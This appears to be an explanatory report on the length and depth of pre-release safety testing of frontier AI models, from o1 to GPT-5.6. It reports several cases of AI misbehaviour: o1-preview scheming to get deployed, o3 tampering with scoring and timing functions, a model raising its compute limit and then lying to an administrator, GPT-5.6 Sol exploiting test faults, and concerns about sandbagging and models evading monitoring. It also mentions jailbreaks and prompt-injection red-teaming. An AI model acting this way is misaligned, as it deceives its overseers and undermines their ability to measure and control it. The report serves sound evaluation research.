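METR adapted the scaffold to these strengths by having the o1 models advise other models and letting the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the basic scaffold. They had smaller, mixed effects on other models, so the basic scaffold seems to have suited o1-preview unusually badly.

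METR also set seven tasks that represented some of the hardest parts of AI research. The adapted o1-preview agent made real progress on two of them, somewhat less than the best public model. Problems with the speed of METR's connection to the model made this comparison imprecise, and METR had no time to make it more precise before the launch, which came three days after its testing ended.

### Why METR could not set an upper bound

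An evaluator looking for danger needs both a model's test results and an upper bound on its ability, a level it would not exceed even when pushed by a skilled and determined user. METR found no performance above that of the best public model, but it could not confidently set an upper bound in the time it had.

It gave three reasons. The models' reasoning and planning looked strong to the people who read their output. A little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

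The second reason matters most for the length of testing. Suppose an evaluator spends a day improving its scaffold and a model's score rises from 20 to 35 percent. Another day might raise it to 45 or leave it at 35, and the evaluator can't tell which without trying. It can start to estimate a ceiling only after several more attempts have made little difference. METR had to stop while its improvements were still producing large gains.

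METR thought few of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. It expected better results with more computation while answering, or with slight fine-tuning. More days would have helped METR work on the scaffold, but fine-tuning also requires the developer's permission.

Apollo Research tested the same models for scheming and found that o1-preview could do simple scheming that tends to be visible in its output. In one test, the model behaved as its developers wanted so that it would be deployed, and wrote that it would pursue its own goal afterwards. Apollo believed that o1-preview could not scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe, but its tests could not definitively rule this out, and Apollo had made only a modest effort to elicit the model's capabilities. OpenAI gave no dates for Apollo's access.

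None of this shows that o1-preview was dangerous. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated it low risk for autonomy on the basis of the company's own tests. METR's scores were consistent with that rating but supported it only weakly, because METR could not say how far they understated the model's abilities.

### A new kind of model

The o1 models were hard to test partly because they were a new kind of model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach them to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Evaluators had designed their scaffolds and prompts for earlier models, so a low score could mean that a model lacked an ability or that the scaffold didn't suit it. Testers had to spend part of an already short testing period finding out how the new models worked best before the scores were informative.

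Three months later METR still had this problem with the full o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. METR tested an earlier checkpoint, and the model's system card (OpenAI, 2024) does not give the dates of METR's access. In a simple scaffold, o1 again did worse than a public model. In a tailored scaffold, which let the agent choose among six options at each step, it did better than the best public model did in the simple scaffold, and about as well as people given two hours for each task. It also worked out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by experiment, a task at which no public model had succeeded in METR's tests.

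METR did not consider even the tailored result a good upper bound. It estimated that about 70 percent of o1's failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool-use formats it had trained the model on, information that might have saved METR days of guesswork.

METR published its fuller account of o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 31 January 2025, according to its list of evaluations. That was eight weeks after o1's release and fourteen weeks after the upgraded Sonnet's. Until then, outsiders had only the system card's summary for o1.

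OpenAI's own scores for o1-preview also changed as its testing methods did. In September it reported that the final version solved 43 percent of high-school-level hacking puzzles, none at college level and about 7 percent at professional level. In December, after updating its methodology, it reported 50, 25 and 16 percent for o1-preview. OpenAI called such differences slight and did not explain what it had changed. The puzzles or the scoring may have become easier, so the increase doesn't prove that OpenAI had become better at elicitation, but it does show that the launch scores were provisional.

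### Which o1 the testers had

In December 2024, the blogger thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had largely not tested the model it was releasing. He asked the company which results applied to the full o1, and two days later had received no substantive answer.

The card supports much of his complaint. METR had an earlier checkpoint, and OpenAI's own catastrophic-risk results came from a "near-final" version. OpenAI estimated how often o1 deceived its users by analysing answers from o1-preview. OpenAI did warn that the public model's exact scores might vary.

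In OpenAI's September tests, a near-final o1-preview solved 27 percent of the high-school hacking puzzles and 2.5 percent of the professional ones, well below the final version's scores. OpenAI could report the difference because it had both versions, but an outside evaluator with only the earlier one could not have measured it. The difference did not change OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, which was low either way.

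### The joint American and British tests

In the autumn of 2024 the American and British AI Safety Institutes, now CAISI and UK AISI, began to test models together before release, starting with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes had never before shared results from parallel tests of this kind. They had cooperated less closely on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June. Anthropic reported that the British institute had tested a near-final version of that model and passed its results to the American institute. METR also did an initial exploration of the June model and published its report on 30 October.

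In their technical report on the upgraded model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe "a limited period of access" to a pre-deployment version. They give no number of days. They do list what they had to fit in:

1. Staff ran preliminary tests on a practice set of tasks and read through the results for faults.
2. They corrected their prompts and test environments.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
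4. They reviewed the results, fixed a few bugs they had missed, and prepared a report.

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published them on 19 November. They tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, including AI development. On most multiple-choice questions about biological research, the model scored well below human experts, but with software tools it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It solved 32.5 percent of the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best model used for comparison. Publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked in most cases.

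US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which summarizes these findings, calls them preliminary and says that more time and resources could have widened their scope. The institutes add in the technical report that users would probably find better ways than their staff had to improve the model's performance and bypass its safeguards. The limited time and resources affect the jailbreak result least, because a tester who breaks a safeguard in a few days has shown that it can be broken. A low hacking score after a short test is much less conclusive.

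The second joint test was of o1, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again mention a limited period of access without giving its length. They tested an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, and this time they did not test safeguards. The model also made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its answers. Staff adjusted their prompts, added ways for the agent to recover from errors and ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks, made more corrections and ran the full set again, whereas they had needed only one full run with Claude.

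The two teams came to different conclusions about o1's hacking ability. The Americans found it the strongest model they had tried, with 45 percent of their 40 challenges solved against 35 percent for the next best. It also went on solving challenges late in long attempts, when other models had mostly stopped making progress. The British team found that o1 solved 36 percent of tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, while the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 46 percent. (One line in the technical report gives o1 46 percent as well, but the results section and the summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both give 36.)

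In the first joint test, the British team had recorded 36 percent for the same Claude model at the same level of difficulty, ten percentage points away from its new figure. The second test had only 13 tasks at this level, so the gap is little more than one task and may be chance. The team had also tested a pre-release version the first time. Still, without the second measurement, the score might have looked like a fixed property of the model.

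UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities because of "the time constraints and limitations of this testing exercise". It had tried only one agent design, which it had not tuned to particular tasks, and only two of its tasks were at expert level. With more days, the team could have tried other agents, but it could have used much harder tasks only if somebody had already built them.

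METR and the British institute used different tasks and scaffolds, and both failed to establish how capable an o1 model could be. Both tested early versions of o1 that had faults in tool use, so their failures aren't fully independent, but a mistake made by only one evaluator can't explain both.

### One week for GPT-4.5 and one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days, but OpenAI did not give the dates. METR ran "quick experiments" on autonomy and AI research, and placed the model between GPT-4o and o1. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50 percent reliability.

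This week was easier to use than the one with o1-preview. METR already had a scaffold optimised for o1, although GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and may have needed a different one. OpenAI also showed METR some of its internal test results and helped it interpret them. METR compared these with its own quick results, and the two seemed to agree. This method saves time, but the evaluator has to trust the developer's choice of what to share.

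GPT-4.5 was also less worrying. OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model because it performed worse than o1 on most of the company's catastrophic-risk tests. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged in its account of METR's work that tests of a fully trained model can give only limited assurance. It suggested that evaluators might also need to test models during development and check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test).

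OpenAI did less new red teaming for GPT-4.5. It prioritized reusing difficult prompts that people had written while attacking two of its other recent systems over a new round of human attacks, so GPT-4.5 has no red-teaming period to compare with those of earlier models.

The only figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic also released in February 2025, comes from METR, which miclchen quotes as saying that most of the work it reported took place "in a single week". This is METR's working time, whereas the seven days for GPT-4.5 are an access window, so the two figures are not directly comparable. METR may have had access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for longer than a week, and its statement does not establish how much of the week fell before the release. METR published its report on 4 April.

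### Gemini 1.5 Pro, a year earlier

Google DeepMind had reported a longer period for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. According to its technical report, which miclchen quotes, external testing groups had access to a February 2024 checkpoint for "a number of weeks". They had black-box access, so they could send the model prompts and read its answers but could not inspect its internal workings.

The Gemini figure shows that a developer could give outsiders several weeks with one checkpoint in 2024, longer than METR's six or seven days. But it is too vague to show how much time later evaluators lost, if they lost any. "A number of weeks" could mean as few as two, and METR had its first o1 model for two weeks. Google also announced the model in the same month as the date of the checkpoint, so some of those weeks probably came after the announcement.

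### Windows before and after 20 January 2025

The table divides the launches into those before and after 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as US president. OpenAI did not say when METR had its seven days with GPT-4.5, so the table places that model by its launch date.

| Launch | Outside evaluator | Version tested | Length of access or testing | 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
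| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | unnamed groups | February checkpoint | "a number of weeks" | before |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | UK AISI | near-final | no figure known | before |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | o1-mini | 12 days | before |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | o1-preview | 6 days, or 14 with the early version | before |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | pre-deployment version | "limited period" | before |
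| o1, 5 December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | early version without all safeguards | "limited period" | before |
| o1, 5 December 2024 | METR | earlier checkpoint | no figure known | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | not known | most work in one week | after |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | earlier checkpoint | 7 days | after |

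## April 2025: o3 and the report that months had become days

On Friday 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its most powerful models from months to days. Five days later, OpenAI released o3, a more capable reasoning model than o1, together with the smaller o4-mini. Readers can check several of the newspaper's claims against the system card that the company published the same day (OpenAI, 2025).

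### What the eight sources said

According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models. They also said that testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. By comparison, GPT-4's testers had up to six months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. OpenAI, however, had given six months as the length of its whole effort to make GPT-4 safer.

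One person involved in testing o3 said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. Demand had since grown, the person said, and the company wanted to release models faster, which was "a recipe for disaster". OpenAI was also under pressure to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to sources cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

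The sources also complained about which versions OpenAI tested. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the models the public would use. OpenAI had also committed to testing customised versions of its models for misuse, which means training a copy on specialised data to see, for example, how much it could help someone develop a biological weapon. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

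Some summaries of the report went further. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI researchers said the company no longer rigorously tested its models for risks such as the creation of biological weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the o3 system card, which describes four sets of biological tests. The narrower complaint about customised versions is much more consistent with the card.

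OpenAI doesn't seem to have denied that testing had become shorter. According to Windows Central, it said automating some of the tests had allowed it to reduce the time. It also said it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. As with GPT-4o, the two sides disagreed mostly about whether the time was enough.

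### Less than a week, or fifteen days

The shortest testing time in the report was less than a week, for some of o3's testers. This was partly a forecast, because testing would end when o3 was released, and OpenAI was thought to be planning that for as early as the following week. OpenAI did release o3 the following week, so anyone who received the model on 10 April had six days to test it.

METR had longer. OpenAI wrote in the system card that METR's work on the two models "spanned 15 days". METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list of its published evaluations, dates the o3 report to launch day, so METR must have started by 2 April. This was the longest testing period published for METR up to then, slightly longer than it had with the early version of o1-preview in 2024 and twice as long as it had with GPT-4.5 in February.

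OpenAI gave no length for anyone else's work.

| Outside group | What it tested | Version | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | autonomy | earlier checkpoints | 15 days |
| Apollo Research | deception and scheming | early checkpoints and launch candidates | not published |
| Pattern Labs | cyberattacks | early checkpoints and launch candidates | not published |
| American AI Safety Institute | cyberattacks, biology | early checkpoints and launch candidates | not published |
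| UK AISI | cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, early safeguards | early checkpoints and launch candidates | not published |
| Red teamers | weaknesses in handling images | several near-final checkpoints | not published |

Both figures could be right if they count access to different versions of o3, as the table suggests. OpenAI said it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates, the versions it was considering for release, but it described METR's results as coming only from earlier checkpoints. For example, an evaluator that received a checkpoint on 2 April and the launch candidate on 10 April would have had two weeks with some version of o3 but less than a week with the launch candidate, the version that mattered most. METR had similarly split its time between versions of o1-preview.

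It's also possible that the newspaper's sources were OpenAI staff or members of groups that OpenAI brought in later than METR. They were anonymous, so outsiders can't match the shortest figure to a row in the table.

METR used its 15 days to measure the longest tasks each model could complete with 50 percent reliability, based on how long the tasks take a person. It estimated about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both models did better than any other public model and better than METR had projected from earlier trends. OpenAI helped by sharing some of its internal results, as it had for GPT-4.5.

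METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1 percent of its attempts. One task asked the model to make a program run faster. In 5 of 24 experiments, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timing functions to record an implausibly short run. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. It saw no sign that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but it could not rule this out from the model's outputs alone. Detecting it reliably would probably require analysing a model's internal reasoning, which depends on how deep evaluators' access is as well as how long it lasts.

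Apollo found deception too. In one test it gave o3 or o4-mini (the card doesn't specify which) a budget of 100 computing credits, too few for the job, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. Apollo thought neither model was likely to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Outside testers of o3 found unexpected behaviour in the time they had. This counts against the idea that the testing was a formality, though nobody can say what they would have found with another month.

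### How much time automation saves

OpenAI made its fullest case for faster testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, four days after the newspaper's report and a day before o3's launch. The company said that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up. Experts would still carry out "deep dives" to make sure that these tests measured the right things.

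The biological tests in the o3 system card show how automated grading saves time. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, to write long-form questions about five stages of making a biological threat, along with detailed marking schemes. A version of o1-preview without safeguards then graded the answers, and staff compared its grades with a biosecurity expert's and made corrections. Setting this up takes a lot of skilled labour, but OpenAI can then put the same questions to every new checkpoint without waiting for an expert to mark hundreds of answers.

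OpenAI ran tests of this kind throughout the training of o3 and o4-mini and on intermediate checkpoints, and ended with automated tests of the launch candidates. The final days before launch were only part of its testing, as with GPT-4o. If the newspaper's sources were counting only those days, the company could have run every planned test in that time, but it would have had less opportunity to investigate a strange result.

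Automation saves less time when a model can do something new. o3 could browse the internet, so it could look up the answers to some tests, and OpenAI had to judge test by test whether this had inflated the scores. For hacking puzzles, OpenAI published only the results from runs without browsing. Given 12 attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 89 percent of those at high-school level, 68 percent at college level and 59 percent at professional level.

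OpenAI also introduced a new hacking test for these models, in which they had to attack a simulated computer network from start to finish. Neither model succeeded on its own or with hints, but both often did when staff gave them part of the code for the attack. OpenAI tracked how far each attempt got but warned that this measure was rough, since its method could not detect some necessary steps. Staff can rerun such a test on the next model with little effort, but for o3 they had to build it and work out what the results meant.

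Some of the time saved may have come from testing for fewer things. OpenAI's persuasion tests of GPT-4o had been slow. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that under the new framework, the company would no longer assess before release whether its models could dangerously persuade or manipulate people. Instead, it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. An outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a launch.

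The o3 launch was the first under the new framework, which OpenAI had published only the day before. OpenAI must therefore have done most of the testing before outsiders could read the rules that the testing was meant to satisfy.

### Nearly identical checkpoints

OpenAI replied to the complaint about checkpoints by saying that the versions it tested were nearly identical to the final models. The complaint mostly doesn't apply to OpenAI's own catastrophic-risk results, because the last round of tests covered the launch candidates. It is a stronger objection to the outside results, since METR had earlier checkpoints and OpenAI published no comparison of their scores with those of the released models.

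OpenAI's own tests of o1-preview had shown how much lower a near-final version can score than the final one. The same may not be true of o3, but OpenAI didn't support the claim that the versions were "nearly identical," though it could have done so with a few numbers.

### The versions OpenAI did not train

OpenAI replied that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning to create customised versions. It said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

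Developers can customise a model for such tests by removing its refusals or by training it to be better at a specific dangerous task, as a well-equipped attacker might. OpenAI clearly did the first with o3, and published results for "helpful-only" versions, the card's example of "custom post-training". But removing refusals only reveals what a model already knows, and the newspaper's sources were concerned with task-specific training. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's report on o3-mini, an earlier and smaller model, mentioned a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models.

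Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked for these tests in leading companies' public reports. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he praised OpenAI as the only one that had committed to them, but found limited evidence that it was following through. He argued that companies underestimate their models' risks without such tests. A reader who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022 replied that everyone at the time had expected it to eventually include fine-tuning. Another pointed out that even a fine-tuned version tested before launch would not be the most capable one, because people keep building better software around a model after its release.

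The omission of task-specific training matters more the closer a model is to a danger threshold. If a model is far below, extra training is unlikely to change the verdict, but o3 was not far below. OpenAI wrote that several of its biological tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its "High" threshold and required stronger safeguards before release. On one set of questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, the helpful-only o3 with internet access did better than the median expert, though worse than the experts' consensus answers. The Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model had reached the threshold. Task-specific training was the obvious way to find out how far below it they were, and would have been most informative at this launch.

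OpenAI was right that no outside rule required it to safety-test fine-tuned models, but it had committed to doing so itself. According to Adler, the updated framework no longer required those tests. He wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that the company had updated the document. None of the accounts establishes whether OpenAI had skipped the tests for lack of time. The tests need special datasets and outside experts, so cost could also be the reason.

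### Launches without a safety report

Several other models released that spring and summer had no system card at launch to compare with the press reports. The companies may still have tested them, and a card might not have said how long the testing took, since the o3 card gives only one duration. But a card would at least have recorded what the company tested and who else had access.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that a Google spokesperson told them the company had completed "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when they asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model.

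Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, the day of o3's launch. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, called the card's information on safety tests "meager". Google denied that it had broken its commitments to publish such information, and said it writes one detailed technical report for each family of models once the family is generally available. Gülen (2025) adds in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes these reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, and keeps some of its safety findings for a separate audit.

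This explanation depends on what counts as a release. The public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro while Google still classed it as experimental, so a testing window that ended at general availability would include weeks of public use. British lawmakers objected to this in an August letter. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, according to Fortune (2025).

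By that definition, UK AISI had no testing window. Google told *Time* that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March. Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. If it did so before releasing them, this is a clearer loss of pre-release access than anything recorded for o3.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as o3 and said it would not publish a safety report. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. OpenAI had said much the same about GPT-4.5 two months earlier but still published a system card.

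Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful recent models. The word matters because OpenAI promised in the updated framework to publish its findings with each *frontier* release. A model that adds little to what is already public may well need less testing, but outsiders need to see some results to check this.

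OpenAI also first released deep research, a tool that carries out long investigations online, weeks before publishing its system card. Meta published a report with Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised it as too short.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered no explanation when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. It did not reply to questions from Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied that it had done no testing. He said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

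After the launch, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When they asked for its surname, it searched the internet and answered "MechaHitler", a name an earlier version had given itself. xAI said it had investigated at once and changed the model's instructions. These faults have little to do with biological weapons or hacking, so xAI could have run the evaluations Hendrycks described and still missed them.

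xAI later published reports for some of its models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April 2026, covers malicious use and loss of control, along with the model's abilities in weapons of mass destruction, hacking and manipulation.

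## From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, August 2025 to late 2026

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August. miclchen, who compiled these dates, found no recent model with a longer documented access window. METR's access began only three months after the press reported that OpenAI's testers were getting "just days".

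### Four weeks with GPT-5

METR says its evaluation of GPT-5 lasted three weeks. It isn't clear whether METR kept its access until the launch. If it did, it had the model for exactly 20 working days, which is appropriate for most evaluations under a European Union code of practice.

METR may have had little more time than it had for o3. OpenAI reported that METR's work on o3 spanned 15 days, but miclchen quotes METR as saying that it took "only three weeks". The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. OpenAI more clearly changed how much it let METR see and how many of METR's questions it answered.

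METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers June to August, calls the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward". METR used AI to review the model's written chain of thought and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR had been unable to rule that out for o3 from the model's outputs alone.

OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about things METR couldn't test from outside. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Such a checklist can also save evaluators from having to guess about tool-use formats, as METR did with o1.

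Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that "increased access (plus improved evals science)" had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than those of past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR had ended its evaluation of o1-preview unable to say how capable the model might be, but after evaluating GPT-5 it concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to lead to catastrophe through AI speeding up AI research or through models surviving independently of people.

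OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports that two other outside groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email in the hope that the model will obey them. The groups reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable, and OpenAI made some fixes in response before the release.

Microsoft's red team spent "several weeks" testing multiple checkpoints. More than 70 of its experts took part, and automated tools expanded the testing to almost a million hostile conversations.

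OpenAI said its entire red-teaming effort took more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. That is about 125 forty-hour weeks in total, or an average of about 12.5 hours per person.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its "High" threshold, but it treated the model as having reached that threshold and turned on the required safeguards. It had earlier decided that o3, which was also close to the threshold, fell short. Determining whether a model has reached the threshold can take a long time. A developer that assumes it has can spend less time measuring exactly how dangerous the model is, but must then test whether the safeguards work.

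### A delay for an open model

In July 2025, while METR was testing GPT-5, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. It had planned to release the model the following week and had already delayed it once that summer. Sam Altman wrote that the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not yet know how long this would take, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release*.

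Altman's reason was that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." If testers find a problem in ChatGPT after a launch, OpenAI can change the model, add a filter or block an account. It can't do any of this to a copy of the weights on someone else's computer, so it has to rely more on testing before the release.

OpenAI released its open models in early August, a few days before GPT-5, so the second delay lasted about a month at most. Altman said the extra time was for testing and review, not for building new safeguards, but he gave no breakdown. He postponed this launch when it was only days away, whereas OpenAI's leaders had refused to change GPT-4o's date when safety staff asked for more time.

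### Three launches in the autumn of 2025

Outside evaluators had much less time with Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI received an early snapshot on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model a week later. miclchen quotes these details from Anthropic's system card, and also quotes a paper by Stein and colleagues, who report that UK AISI and Apollo Research both had less than a week to evaluate the model.

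Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". This acknowledgement from the developer is useful evidence because most earlier complaints about short testing windows had come from evaluators or anonymous employees.

UK AISI therefore had the drawback of testing an early version but did not get the extra time that usually comes with one. It had only five working days to produce its results.

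METR first had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November, 15 days before OpenAI launched it on 19 November (*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*, 2025). Because of a possible bug in the final checkpoint, METR had about two days to collect most of its results before it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR still reached a firmer conclusion than it had with o1-preview, largely because it asked a narrower question. It had already assessed GPT-5 and now asked whether Codex-Max was a small, low-risk step beyond it. METR estimated that Codex-Max could complete software tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes with 50 percent reliability, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The estimate for Codex-Max ranged from 75 minutes to almost six hours, but even an aggressive projection of the trend over the next six months stayed below 20 hours. METR judged that models at that level would be unlikely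 to pose the risks it was studying.

The early checkpoint also let METR's staff read through its failed attempts before the final results came in, to see whether the model or the task was at fault. They found seven faulty tasks. Leaving these out raised the estimate for the final model to 3 hours 28 minutes, which didn't change the conclusion. Checking by hand is slow, and most of what staff learn about a faulty task also applies to the next checkpoint.

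METR left some work unfinished. It compared its scaffold with the one OpenAI had built for the model but couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks. It checked the visible reasoning from only 81 attempts for signs of deliberate underperformance, and some of those attempts were by the early version. It also didn't assess the risk that a model might sabotage work inside its developer's company, because a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with OpenAI.

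METR's conclusion also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. The company said that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, and that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR said this review had changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

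Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, five days after Codex-Max. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, UK AISI tested the model for eight days, starting on 13 November. If those were consecutive calendar days, testing ended on the 20th and Anthropic had a few days to consider the results.

CAISI had "a one-week window, which included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". Few other entries in the record distinguish how long an evaluator had access from how long it spent testing.

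### Claude Opus 4.6 and Apollo's decision

Anthropic released its next major model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February 2026. miclchen reports that CAISI again had one week to test it, but UK AISI had only three working days. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 would have included six working days, so its testing time had halved in about ten weeks.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. The first arrived twelve days before the launch, but Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter. Anthropic's system card doesn't give the length of that window.

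Apollo decided not to provide a formal assessment. Anthropic explained in the card that Apollo expected to need "a significant amount of time" to develop the necessary experiments. Apollo thought it would have to design new tests, so it was not simply short of time to run its usual ones.

METR handled a short testing window differently in 2024, when it published its o1-preview scores with a warning. This approach gives readers some information, because the scores at least show what a model can do. Apollo looks for deception, so the reassuring result is finding none. If a test is too weak to detect deception, that result is close to worthless and may reassure readers more than it should. Apollo therefore had a good reason to give no verdict.

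Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment. Apollo's decision isn't evidence that the model was deceptive. Nobody has published how long the new experiments would have taken, so it's unclear whether another week would have been enough.

### Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes the time for testing as limited. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

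METR had a short window for testing and was also reaching the limits of its test method. In its Codex-Max report, METR had said it had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours. A model that succeeds at most of the long tasks in a set might be able to do tasks twice as long or ten times as long, and running the same set for another month would not show which.

SecureBio's testing of GPT-5.5 is better documented. According to OpenAI's system card, again as quoted by miclchen, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, eight days counting both dates. OpenAI released the model later that month. SecureBio reuses many of its biology tests from one model to the next, so it needs less setup than an evaluator starting from nothing, but the eight days had to cover both checkpoints.

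METR lists the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, but gives no dates. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold and updated answers to METR's questions. This was much more than METR had received with the o1 models, but METR still couldn't produce a measurement it trusted.

GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated, exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same scaffold. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range too wide for the figure to mean much. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying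 partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

METR was also concerned about what future models might hide. It said one important question, whether training was teaching models to evade monitoring, was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because answering it requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Extra days with a finished model would not provide that access.

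METR's *November 2025 progress report* had already set out a plan to assess each company periodically instead of concentrating on single models. METR carried out such risk assessments in February and March 2026 and again from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity.

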